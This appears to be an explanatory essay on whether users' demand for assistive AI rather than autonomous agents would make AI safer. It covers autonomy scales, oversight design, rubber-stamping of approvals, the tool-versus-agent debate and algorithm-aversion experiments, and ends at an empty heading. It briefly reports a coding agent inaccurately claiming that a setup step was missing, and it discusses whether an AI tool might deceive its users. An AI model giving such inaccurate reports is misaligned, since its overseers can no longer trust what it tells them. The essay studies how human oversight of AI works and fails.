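# User demand for assistive AI or autonomous agents, and what it means for safety

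## The question and the terms it needs

Assistive AI suggests or carries out single steps while a person decides what happens next. An autonomous agent is AI that pursues a goal through many actions without a person approving each one. Companies now sell both, often in the same product. Some people expect buyers to prefer assistive AI because it leaves them in charge. They conclude that demand would improve safety by steering developers towards systems that people find easier to supervise. That conclusion depends on whether buyers would still choose assistive AI if they had to give something up for it, and on whether having a person in charge makes a system safer.

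Fixing a bug shows how assistive AI differs from an autonomous agent. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, sells an AI product called Copilot and divides its features into "assistive" and "agentic". With the assistive features, a programmer opens the file herself, asks a chat window where the bug might be, starts typing a fix and accepts or rejects each suggested completion. She then runs the tests, describes the change and submits it for review. With the agentic feature described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, she assigns the bug report to Copilot and turns to other work. The agent searches the code, makes a plan, edits the files and runs the tests in its own temporary computing environment. It can then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main code. The programmer makes dozens of small decisions when she uses the assistive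 features, but only one at the start when she uses the agent, and people make another at the end when they accept or reject its result.

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in its access to tools. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about halting AI agents, points to code, files, browsers and outside services, which let a system take actions that a chatbot could only describe. The article also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, from a tool that proposes an action and waits to a system that works continuously unless somebody overrides it. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that firms face a similar continuum when they decide how much of a job to automate, since AI can handle part of a task and leave the rest to a worker.

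### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is how much a system does before a person must decide, approve or intervene. Engineers have graded machines this way for almost fifty years. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Shneiderman (2020) reproduces the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human agrees; at the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto it; and at the tenth, the computer acts without regard to the human.

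Two later scales are the main ones in use today, one for cars and one for AI agents. The standards body SAE International defines the car scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains in plain language what the driver must do at each level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role that its design leaves to the user.

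| Level | Role of an AI agent's user (Feng and colleagues) | Driving automation (SAE International) and the driver's duty (PAVE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | No automation: the person drives; the car only warns or helps for a moment |
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Driver assistance: the car steers or controls speed; the person drives and supervises |
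| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | Partial automation: the car steers and controls speed; the person supervises constantly |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Conditional automation: the person drives when the car requests it |
| 4 | Approver: signs off risky actions and clears obstacles | High automation: no duty to take over; works only in limited conditions |
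| 5 | Observer: reads the logs; can only switch the agent off | Full automation: no duty to take over; works in all conditions |

Equal numbers in the two columns do not mean equal autonomy. A driver using partial automation (SAE Level 2) must watch the road the whole time, but a level 2 agent does its share of the work while the user does something else. The role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI, and the consultant waits until somebody calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is a human whom a largely self-directed agent asks for advice.

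To show that the levels are a design choice, Feng and colleagues apply all five to the same request, using the same model, tools and computer. The user asks for an explanation of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. As an operator, she does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what she opens. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan, leaves the reading to the agent and does the data analysis herself. As a consultant, she comments on a plan that the agent then carries out. She can pause it and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over. As an approver, she says in advance which actions need permission, and the agent then contacts her only when, for example, it reaches a login page or needs her to confirm the report format. As an observer, she receives a finished report.

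Autonomy is separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a calculator program that runs unattended in the background has high autonomy but can do almost nothing. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations, between what an agent can do and what its owner authorises it to do. The question of demand depends on this separation, because if autonomy always rose with capability, buyers could choose only between stronger and weaker AI. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

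One product can cover much of the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and placed ordinary chat at level 1 and some web actions at level 4 within the same ChatGPT interface. SAE International allows for this in cars by assigning a level to the feature in use, so a car can be at different levels during one trip.

### Autonomy and overseeability

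A system is overseeable if its design lets a person see what it is doing, judge it, and stop or undo it. Low autonomy is a separate property. It sometimes makes oversight easier, as people often assume, but a designer can build a system that has only one of the two.

Copilot's cloud agent is an example of high autonomy with good provision for oversight. It can work unwatched for up to 59 minutes, a limit that users cannot extend, and GitHub records every step in commits (saved and labelled changes) and logs. The session log shows which tools the agent used and how it reasoned about the code, and the viewer has a "Stop session" button. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can save its work only to branches set aside for it (separate copies of the code), and the person who requested a change cannot approve it. If the work is bad,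 the team can discard the branch. Whether work can be undone this way depends as much on the task as on the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* classifies saved code changes as reversible and commands to an industrial chemical plant as irreversible.

Shneiderman gives MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, as an example of a simple system that defeated oversight. Its only function was to push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's designers believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. MCAS acted without asking, so it was autonomous within its narrow function, but it was not complex enough to excuse its opacity. Shneiderman's land mine example is a purer case because a mine has hardly any automation and is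 under no human control once somebody has laid it.

Even assistive AI can leave a poor record of how decisions were made. GitHub says that when a programmer works with an assistant in her own editor, their decisions go unrecorded unless she saves them. GitHub is comparing the assistant with an agent it is promoting, and no log can replace the programmer's presence at each decision. Still, a colleague who wants to know a month later why the code changed would learn more from the agent's session.

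Shneiderman proposes plotting automation and human control on separate axes and aiming for a high score on both, as with a modern camera. He accepts that this is not always possible, since an airbag, for example, has to fire before anyone could approve it. For current AI agents, Staufer and colleagues record autonomy and stop controls as separate fields. Of the 30 products, 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that act on their own have no documented way to stop them. High autonomy and limited user control may still be correlated, since the browser agents, at autonomy levels 4 and 5, gave users few chances to step in once a task had begun.

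A design can also permit oversight that people don't carry out. SAE International defines the driver's role by the design of the system, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. Nominal control is a formal power to approve or override that does not change outcomes in practice. Effective oversight is supervision that catches and corrects errors in time. Feng and colleagues worry about nominal control at their level 4, where an approver who has lost interest may approve everything without checking it. An overseeable system makes effective oversight possible but does not guarantee it.

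### What people say, what they choose, and who pays

A stated preference is what people say they would choose, as in a survey, while a revealed preference is what they actually choose when they have to live with the consequences. A programmer might sincerely say in a survey that she wants to check every command an AI runs on her computer, but soon find that checking takes up half her day.

Revealed preferences are better evidence of what people will put up with, but they need careful reading. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has several permission modes. In plan mode it proposes changes without editing the program. In Manual mode it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder freely. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and a bypass mode drops nearly all the checks.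 The last three are forms of auto-approve, a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking permission for each action. In recent versions, most interactive sessions begin in auto mode. Even in Manual mode, the permission prompt for a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode from then on. Using auto mode therefore reflects a choice by users who switched from Manual mode, but users who never opened the settings may only have accepted Anthropic's default.

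The user is not always the customer. On GitHub's business plans, an administrator has to enable the cloud agent before any programmer can use it, and Anthropic lets administrators turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. The employer pays for the product and judges it by cost and output, while the employee deals with the interruptions or the loss of control. If the two want different things, the seller's orders reflect what the employer wants. These products can also affect people who don't buy them. A cyclist hit by a car on partial automation bears an externality, which is harm to someone who took no part in the decision.

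### The hopeful argument

The debate over assistive and autonomous AI predates the products. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky complained that a research institute concerned with AI risk was neglecting the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously the form AGI would take. The writer Gwern answered that AI confined to supporting humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than AI that acts. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) finds much the same division today, with Max Tegmark arguing for controllable tools and Gwern still representing the case for agents, and notes that the debate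 often rests only on normative arguments.

Shneiderman writes that most consumers, industrial supervisors, physicians and airline pilots have no interest in computer autonomy and want reliable systems that improve their own performance. He cites no survey or sales figures for this claim. He also expects designs that combine high automation with high human control to be more widely adopted, so his account implies demand for more controllable systems, not necessarily less autonomous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor take a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

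Set out in full, the argument from demand to safety makes five claims, and they call for different evidence.

1. People value control over what AI does for them. Surveys bear on this, as do experiments that can tell a wish to decide from a belief that one would decide better. Algorithm aversion, which is choosing human judgement over an algorithm that is known to perform better, could come from either.
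2. They will give something up for it. Survey answers cost nothing, so they are weak evidence here. Laboratory experiments can measure the control premium, the payoff a person gives up in order to decide for themselves. Outside the laboratory there are the cars people buy, the autopilots they switch on and the permissions they grant to AI agents.
3. Firms will supply it. The evidence lies in what companies ship, at what price and with which default settings, and in who signs the contract.
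4. The resulting systems will be easier to oversee. To test this one has to inspect designs for logs, stop controls and ways to undo an action. A firm could satisfy a customer's wish for control with an approval button and leave the rest of the system as opaque as before.
5. Easier oversight will lower the risks that matter. Accident records bear on this, and so do trials that compare results with and without a human supervisor. It also depends on whose risks count, because a customer has little selfish reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

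The conclusion needs all five claims to be true, so it is much less certain than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). If the first three claims are false and the last two true, human control is still worth having, but a regulator or an insurer would have to insist on it because customers won't. Companies will give customers the control they asked for if the first three are true, but if the last two are false, those customers will be about as safe as they were without it.

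## What theory predicts about handing over a task

The second claim in the hopeful argument is that people will give something up to stay in control. How much they would have to give up varies, since checking an AI's work can take a minute or as long as doing the job by hand. Economists have models of when a person stops checking, and writers on AI have argued since 2012 about whether the market will favour tools or agents.

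### A rule for one person and one task

A small formula shows the trade-off. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real people rarely calculate like this. A person hands over a task when

c·t > (p_a − p_s)·L + k

- c is the value of the person's time, in dollars per hour.
- t is the time that supervision takes, in hours.
- p_a is the probability that the AI fails when it works alone.
- p_s is the probability of failure when the person supervises.
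- L is what a failure costs the person, in dollars.
- k is what deciding for herself is worth to her, in dollars, apart from any effect on the result.

The left side is the cost of supervising. The right side is what she loses by not supervising, which is the extra expected loss from failures plus k, the control premium for a single task. Laboratory experiments have tried to measure this premium.

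Suppose a programmer values her time at $40 an hour and needs half an hour to supervise a job, so supervision costs $20. The AI fails 3 per cent of the time alone and 1 per cent of the time under supervision, and a failure costs her $500. Leaving the AI unsupervised therefore adds 0.02 × $500, or $10, to her expected loss. She hands over the job unless k exceeds $10. Each of the other rows in the table changes one number in this example.

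| Case | Cost of supervising | Extra expected loss | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 | $10 | Hands over unless k exceeds $10 |
| Unsupervised failure at 10% instead of 3% | $20 | $45 | Supervises, even if k is zero |
| A failure costs $5,000 instead of $500 | $20 | $100 | Supervises, even if k is zero |
| Unsupervised failure at 1.5% instead of 3% | $20 | $2.50 | Hands over unless k exceeds $17.50 |

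In the second and third rows, she supervises whether or not she likes being in control. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for assistive AI, when she is only reacting to an unreliable product. She would stop supervising once the product improved.

As models become more reliable, p_a approaches p_s and the extra loss approaches zero. The rule becomes c·t > k, and she keeps supervising only if control for its own sake is worth at least $20 a job to her, or $200 a day at ten such jobs a day. She takes longer to hand over jobs with expensive failures. With k at zero, she hands over a job with a $500 failure once supervision prevents fewer than 4 failures in 100, and a job with a $5,000 failure once it prevents fewer than 4 in 1,000. People also give better models bigger jobs. Somebody who has stopped checking small edits may now be deciding whether to let an agent move a customer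 database, where both t and L are larger. Supervision could therefore persist on the newest and largest tasks while it disappears from older ones.

The probabilities in the rule are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. An agent with a 3 per cent failure rate will complete 20 jobs without a failure more than half the time, and a user who has seen such a run may estimate that p_a is close to zero. L covers only the user's own losses, so harm to strangers does not affect her choice. In a company, the employer pays for the time and for most failures, while k belongs to the employee.

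The rule also treats the choice as all or nothing. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a supervisor who keeps adjusting how much to check and when to switch between human direction and autonomous work. It illustrates this with the log of a real coding agent. The agent tried to read a file at the wrong path, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing from code it had inspected, although the step was there. A supervisor who saw the first mistake might have checked the later report more carefully. Errors also occur in the paper's human-directed mode because the AI's suggestions still enter the work, so p_s in the example is 1 per cent and not zero.

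*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) focuses on supervision time. It argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. It says chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check them in seconds. For longer tasks with higher stakes, it predicts that firms will have a private incentive to deploy AI without verifying its work.

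Catalini and colleagues also expect human supervisors to get worse. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and if AI takes those tasks, fewer people will become expert enough to check its work. In the rule, p_s then rises towards p_a. This narrows the gap between them, as an improvement in the AI would, and gives the buyer the same reason to stop supervising, even though the work has become no safer. These predictions come from a theoretical model, not from measurements of what firms do.

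### Formal and real authority

Control can also pass to an AI without anyone deciding to hand over the task. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They were writing about companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

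Their model has a boss and a subordinate, and several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss's favourite project would earn her B. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she earns αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at an effort cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply. He learns it with probability e. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could turn out very badly. Her expected payoff is

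E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The second term is the value of rubber-stamping. By this formula, investigating more is worth (1 − αe)·B to her per unit of E. If the subordinate has a proposal half the time and it gives her half of what she could have had, that value is 75 per cent of B. If he has one 90 per cent of the time and it gives her 95 per cent, the value falls to about 15 per cent of B, so she investigates less and approves more. She keeps all her formal power, but he now makes most of the decisions.

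A user with an approval button is in much the same position. As the AI's proposals get better, she gains less by examining them. Her control may become nominal even though she acts sensibly at every step, so rubber-stamping isn't always due to laziness. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and really override the recommendation. It adds that whoever selects the options can shape a decision without having the final say.

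Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two of them, overload and urgency, fit AI agents closely. A boss with many subordinates pays less attention to each. When a project will soon be out of date, she investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without looking. Somebody who runs six coding agents at once, all waiting for permission to continue, is both overloaded and in a hurry. Gans (2017) considers the same problem for machine predictions in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. In his slides, he considers what happens if a person's judgement gets worse as she monitors more kinds of situation, and he assigns the wider range of situations to machine authority. The abstract reports a related result, that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

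The model also allows for contingent delegation, which falls between full approval and full delegation. The subordinate starts without asking, and the boss can stop the project later but loses something by doing so. She stops it only when leaving it alone would do more damage than that loss. A coding agent that works on its own branch operates roughly this way, and the programmer can overrule it in practice because she can easily discard the branch. She can undo much less when an agent sends emails to customers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar shift in the supervisor's work, from controlling each moment to planning beforehand and learning afterwards.

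The model assumes that nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, so a contract can only settle who will decide. This is partly true of delegation to AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that older automated systems worked with fixed actions and set workflows, whereas agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion. The theory also suggests that a boss will tend to delegate decisions that matter little to her, decisions on which she trusts the subordinate, and novel decisions on which she has no expertise. If people treat AI the same way, they will hand over some of the work they are least able to check.

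Part of the original theory does not fit AI well. A boss gives a human subordinate the final say partly to motivate him, since he will investigate harder if nobody can overrule him. There is no obvious reason to motivate software this way. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) therefore applies the problem of effort to the human working alongside the AI. An employer has an AI that finds the best project with probability E at no extra cost, and an employee who can also investigate with effort. The employee's effort falls as the AI improves. It falls further if the AI has the final say, because his own findings then count less often. The paper calls this falling "asleep at the wheel".

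One of their simple cases shows how much harm this can do. An employee shares the employer's interests and, without AI, would always find the best project. The employer then introduces an AI that finds it half the time and gives the AI the final say. The employee halves his effort, so he finds the project in only half of the cases the AI misses. The total is 75 per cent, which is worse for the employer than having no AI. In this example, the result is lowest when the AI succeeds half the time, and a perfect AI would restore it to 100 per cent.

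Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may deliberately use a less reliable AI than the technology allows, or one whose choices the employee dislikes, to keep the employee working. This result exposes a weakness in the decision rule, which treats p_a and p_s as independent. If a better AI makes its supervisor less attentive, the employer can pay for the half-hour of supervision and get little protection from it.

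Employees' wish for control can still affect what an employer does. Aghion and Tirole observe that workers may accept lower wages in exchange for the right to make certain decisions. A firm might keep its programmers in charge of each change because they would otherwise demand more money or leave. The employer then has a reason to take k into account, but only while workers who value control are hard to replace.

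### Whether the market chooses tools or agents

These models take the AI's design as given, whereas the tool-versus-agent debate is about which design will prevail. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one for a driver to accept or ignore. He describes such software as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would best serve some goal, and then either summarises the calculation for a person, if it is a tool, or carries out the action, if it is an agent. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution.

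He expected advanced AI to be a tool because of this separability and because nearly all existing software could run that way. In arguing that such a tool would be safe, he also assumed that a system built only to calculate and report has no aim of its own and so no reason to deceive its user. He considered the reply that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He called this "shortsighted greed" and thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He allowed that competition could produce agents, but he treated the people who would build them as reckless and did not mention ordinary customers who want to save time.

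The strongest objection is that much software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading software places orders faster than a person can read them. As in the rule above, designers include a human decision where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Advice has risks too, since a summary may omit a downside the user would have cared about. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool searching for the best plan must consider all of its owner's resources. The most useful of these may be the AI itself, so its best advice could be to let the AI act.

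Karnofsky gave up some of his argument in 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He also now thought that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He did not abandon the tool approach, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

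The agents on sale by 2026 support his original premise that planning can be separated from execution, at least in products, as Claude Code's plan mode shows. They count against another of his premises, because companies chose to sell execution as well, and most new AI products no longer work as tools by default. His premise about deception remains untested, because the number of people using agents doesn't show whether a pure tool would mislead them.

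In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised), Gwern explains why companies would add the execution step. The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that speeding up some parts of a process brings diminishing gains when another part stays slow. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed.

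The same arithmetic applies to the programmer. Suppose a job used to take her four hours, and now an agent does it in five minutes and she checks it in 30. An instantaneous agent would save only five more minutes, but a rival who skips the check can deliver in five minutes instead of 35. The cost of keeping a person involved therefore includes whatever extra customers would pay for speed, which the decision rule leaves out.

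People can also become worse than the system they supervise. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, the humans chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, the human's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. In the rule's terms, p_s had risen above p_a, so a player who wanted only to win should have handed the game over to the computer even if supervision had taken no time or effort.

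In the other half of the essay, which is about intelligence, Gwern argues that an AI that can act will also learn better, because it can choose its own data and test its guesses. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves from recorded games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also imitate a tool by only giving advice, so with enough experience to learn when acting does not help, it should never do worse than a tool.

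That last proviso is a weak point because buyers choose among actual products, and an agent that has not learned when to hold back may do worse than a tool that can only advise. Gwern allows for this, predicting that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay or block adoption, but argues that the economic pressure will remain. That pressure for autonomy need not work against oversight. A trading firm cannot approve each order by hand, but it can limit what its software may buy and shut it down when losses reach a set amount.

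By 2026 the evidence largely supported the economic premise. Large companies sell agents, and *Babysitting AI Agents* describes delegation as an increasingly prominent way of using AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Adoption alone does not prove that users want agents, since a company can also sell them because employers want lower costs. The evidence for the premise about intelligence is mixed. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned only to predict a fixed body of text, yet Gwern later noted how well it could imitate agents. Learning without acting had gone further than the essay's argument would suggest, but it had also produced systems that developers could turn into agents by giving them tools, which supports Gwern's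 wider conclusion.

Eric Drexler made a different forecast in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Gwern's reading list summarises it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler's premise is that customers want particular tasks done, and that many specialised AI services, including some that develop new AI, can together do what people would want from a single general system. If so, there would be little commercial need for one agent with broad goals of its own.

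However, somebody can assemble the pieces into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that once people can build safe general AI, building a misaligned agent by the same methods is probably trivial, whether or not the safe system consisted of tools. Drexler, whom it quotes, replies that he does not dismiss worries about agents and that "their importance is assumed, not debated". His proposal is therefore better read as claiming that safer arrangements are available and useful, not that nobody will build anything else.

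Drexler's premise that AI systems would be narrow has held up poorly so far, since the same general-purpose models write code, answer questions and operate web browsers. His idea of selling bounded tasks has done better. Copilot's cloud agent takes single assignments with a fixed time limit, so the customer gets something close to a service, even though a general model does the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned with the design of AI than with the organisations that use it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label does not imply that AI will have small effects. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They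 call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that it understates how much superintelligent AI could change. A more specific objection is that slow organisations may delay the adoption of agents without giving anyone a lasting reason to prefer assistive AI. A company that takes five years to reorganise its work may reorganise it around agents. In their 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues partly answer the first objection by saying they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. On the second, they want institutions to change and society to become more resilient, and do not treat delay as a goal in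 itself.

They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with an easily verified result and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If the gap persists, p_a stays high on open-ended work, and well-informed buyers will go on supervising it. But open-ended work also takes longest to check, so Catalini and colleagues expect firms to skip verifying it. Whether buyers keep supervising or stop checking depends partly on whether they notice the failures. They will usually notice when a program crashes, but a plausible market analysis may be wrong for a year before anyone finds out.

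The growth of agents has therefore only partly tested the claim about organisations. Agents spread early in programming, where automatic tests make much of the checking easy, which fits both the theory of verification costs and the view that adoption depends on more than capability. This is weak evidence about hospitals or power stations, where failures do far more harm and organisations change more slowly. For such settings, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) proposes, among other measures, preventing AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. That restriction would be unnecessary if the operators of those systems could be relied on to insist on human control themselves.

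## Experiments on using and adjusting algorithms

In the decision rule, the wish to decide, k, is a number that each person already has. Psychologists test whether people act on such a wish by having participants choose between a person's forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants earn more if the forecasts they chose are accurate. The algorithm is usually a statistical formula, such as one that predicts a student's grades from an application form. The choices are revealed preferences, although the stakes are rarely more than a few dollars.

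### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such experiments. In the first, 361 people played business-school admissions officers. They saw real information about past applicants, including test scores, work experience and essay quality, and predicted how each applicant had ranked among classmates on a combination of grades, standing with other students and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

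The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. In a practice round of 15 applicants, one group saw how accurate the model was, another saw how accurate their own forecasts were, and another saw both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on the next ten applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer. They could not combine the two.

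People who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the admissions task, human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's. In two later experiments, 410 and then 1,036 people ranked US states by the number of airline passengers departing from them. Their forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's, and those who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect varied in strength, and in the smaller airline experiment it was too weak to rule out chance among people who had seen the model do better.

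Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. Seeing the model make errors lowered their confidence in it in all four experiments that compared the groups, while seeing a human make errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. People also overestimated the model's accuracy. In the larger airline experiment, those with no practice guessed that it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the actual number was six.

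A wish for control cannot fully explain these results. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and another participant, so neither choice let them decide for themselves, but seeing the model's errors still made them less willing to choose it. In the rule's terms, the errors raised people's estimate of p_a, the chance that the AI fails when it works alone, and would have done so even if k were zero. Something besides accuracy also seems to matter. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, and people seemed more willing to bet against a stranger than against themselves, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments too closely.

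In the first experiment, people would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. The 40-cent difference is not a control premium, because people who think their own forecasts are as good as the model's don't believe they are giving up money by using them.

### Letting people adjust the forecasts

Outside a laboratory, people rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, because they can often change what a computer suggests. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) therefore let some participants adjust a model's forecasts. Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

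In the first study, 288 people made forecasts for 20 students and could earn up to $5. The second study had 816 online participants and smaller bonuses. The researchers assigned each person to one set of rules before she chose between the model's forecasts and her own.

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
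| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| 2 | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |

Being able to change the forecasts at all mattered a great deal, but how much people could change them made no detectable difference. On average, people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by only 1.3.

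The first study also had a group who didn't have to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. They saw every forecast from the model and could follow or ignore it. Seeing the forecasts brought people's answers closer to the model's. They ended up about 8 percentiles away, compared with about 19 for people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts.

The third study, with 818 online participants, tested whether people would keep using the model after seeing how it performed. For ten forecasts, half had to accept the model's numbers, a quarter could adjust each number by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust freely. They then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could use the model alone, use only their own judgement, or adjust the model's numbers, with a limit for some people but not others. More than 80 per cent in every group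 kept using the model, either alone or with adjustments. Adjusting its numbers was the most popular method, chosen by 51 to 74 per cent. People who had worked under the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those who had adjusted freely, and about as likely to choose the same method again (53 and 51 per cent).

Some experience of control also seemed to make people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept its numbers. The comparison is complicated by the fact that the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how bad those might be. If the result holds, using assistive AI could make people more willing to accept autonomous agents.

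### A small concession or nominal control

The more encouraging reading of these results is that people will accept a good tool if they have a little control over it. In the first two studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. In the second round of the third study, those who adjusted within the 10-percentile limit had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, much better than the 24.5 of those who relied on themselves and about as good as the 18.2 of those who used the model unchanged. People who adjusted without a limit did worse, at 20.3. A designer could also conclude that limiting users' changes helps keep forecasts accurate.

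The other reading is that people settle for nominal control. If the model predicts the 50th percentile for a student who is actually at the 70th, someone allowed to adjust the forecast by 2 percentiles can only reduce the error from 20 to 18. The bonus in the second study changed only in steps of 5 percentiles of error, so such corrections would rarely have affected anyone's pay. If buyers like nominal control as much as real control, companies have little reason to offer them more.

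The experiments cannot separate these two readings, and both may be true. Weak control was harmless here because the model was better at the task than the people were. But a programmer whose agent is about to delete the wrong database needs enough control to stop it, and wanting "some control" does not guarantee that she will ask for enough. No version of the experiment offered a system that was easier to oversee, such as one that showed when its forecasts were likely to be wrong.

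The insensitivity to the limit's size may also be partly due to the design. Each participant saw only one limit, so nobody compared 2 percentiles with 10, as a shopper comparing products might. Dietvorst and colleagues add that a limit of 1 percentile might have put people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more. A further experiment with 2,014 people suggests that the effect of allowing adjustments is largely not specific to algorithms. When participants could adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing another person's forecasts rose from 21 to 41 per cent. People apparently want a say over any advice they must commit to, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

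### When adjustment lowers accuracy

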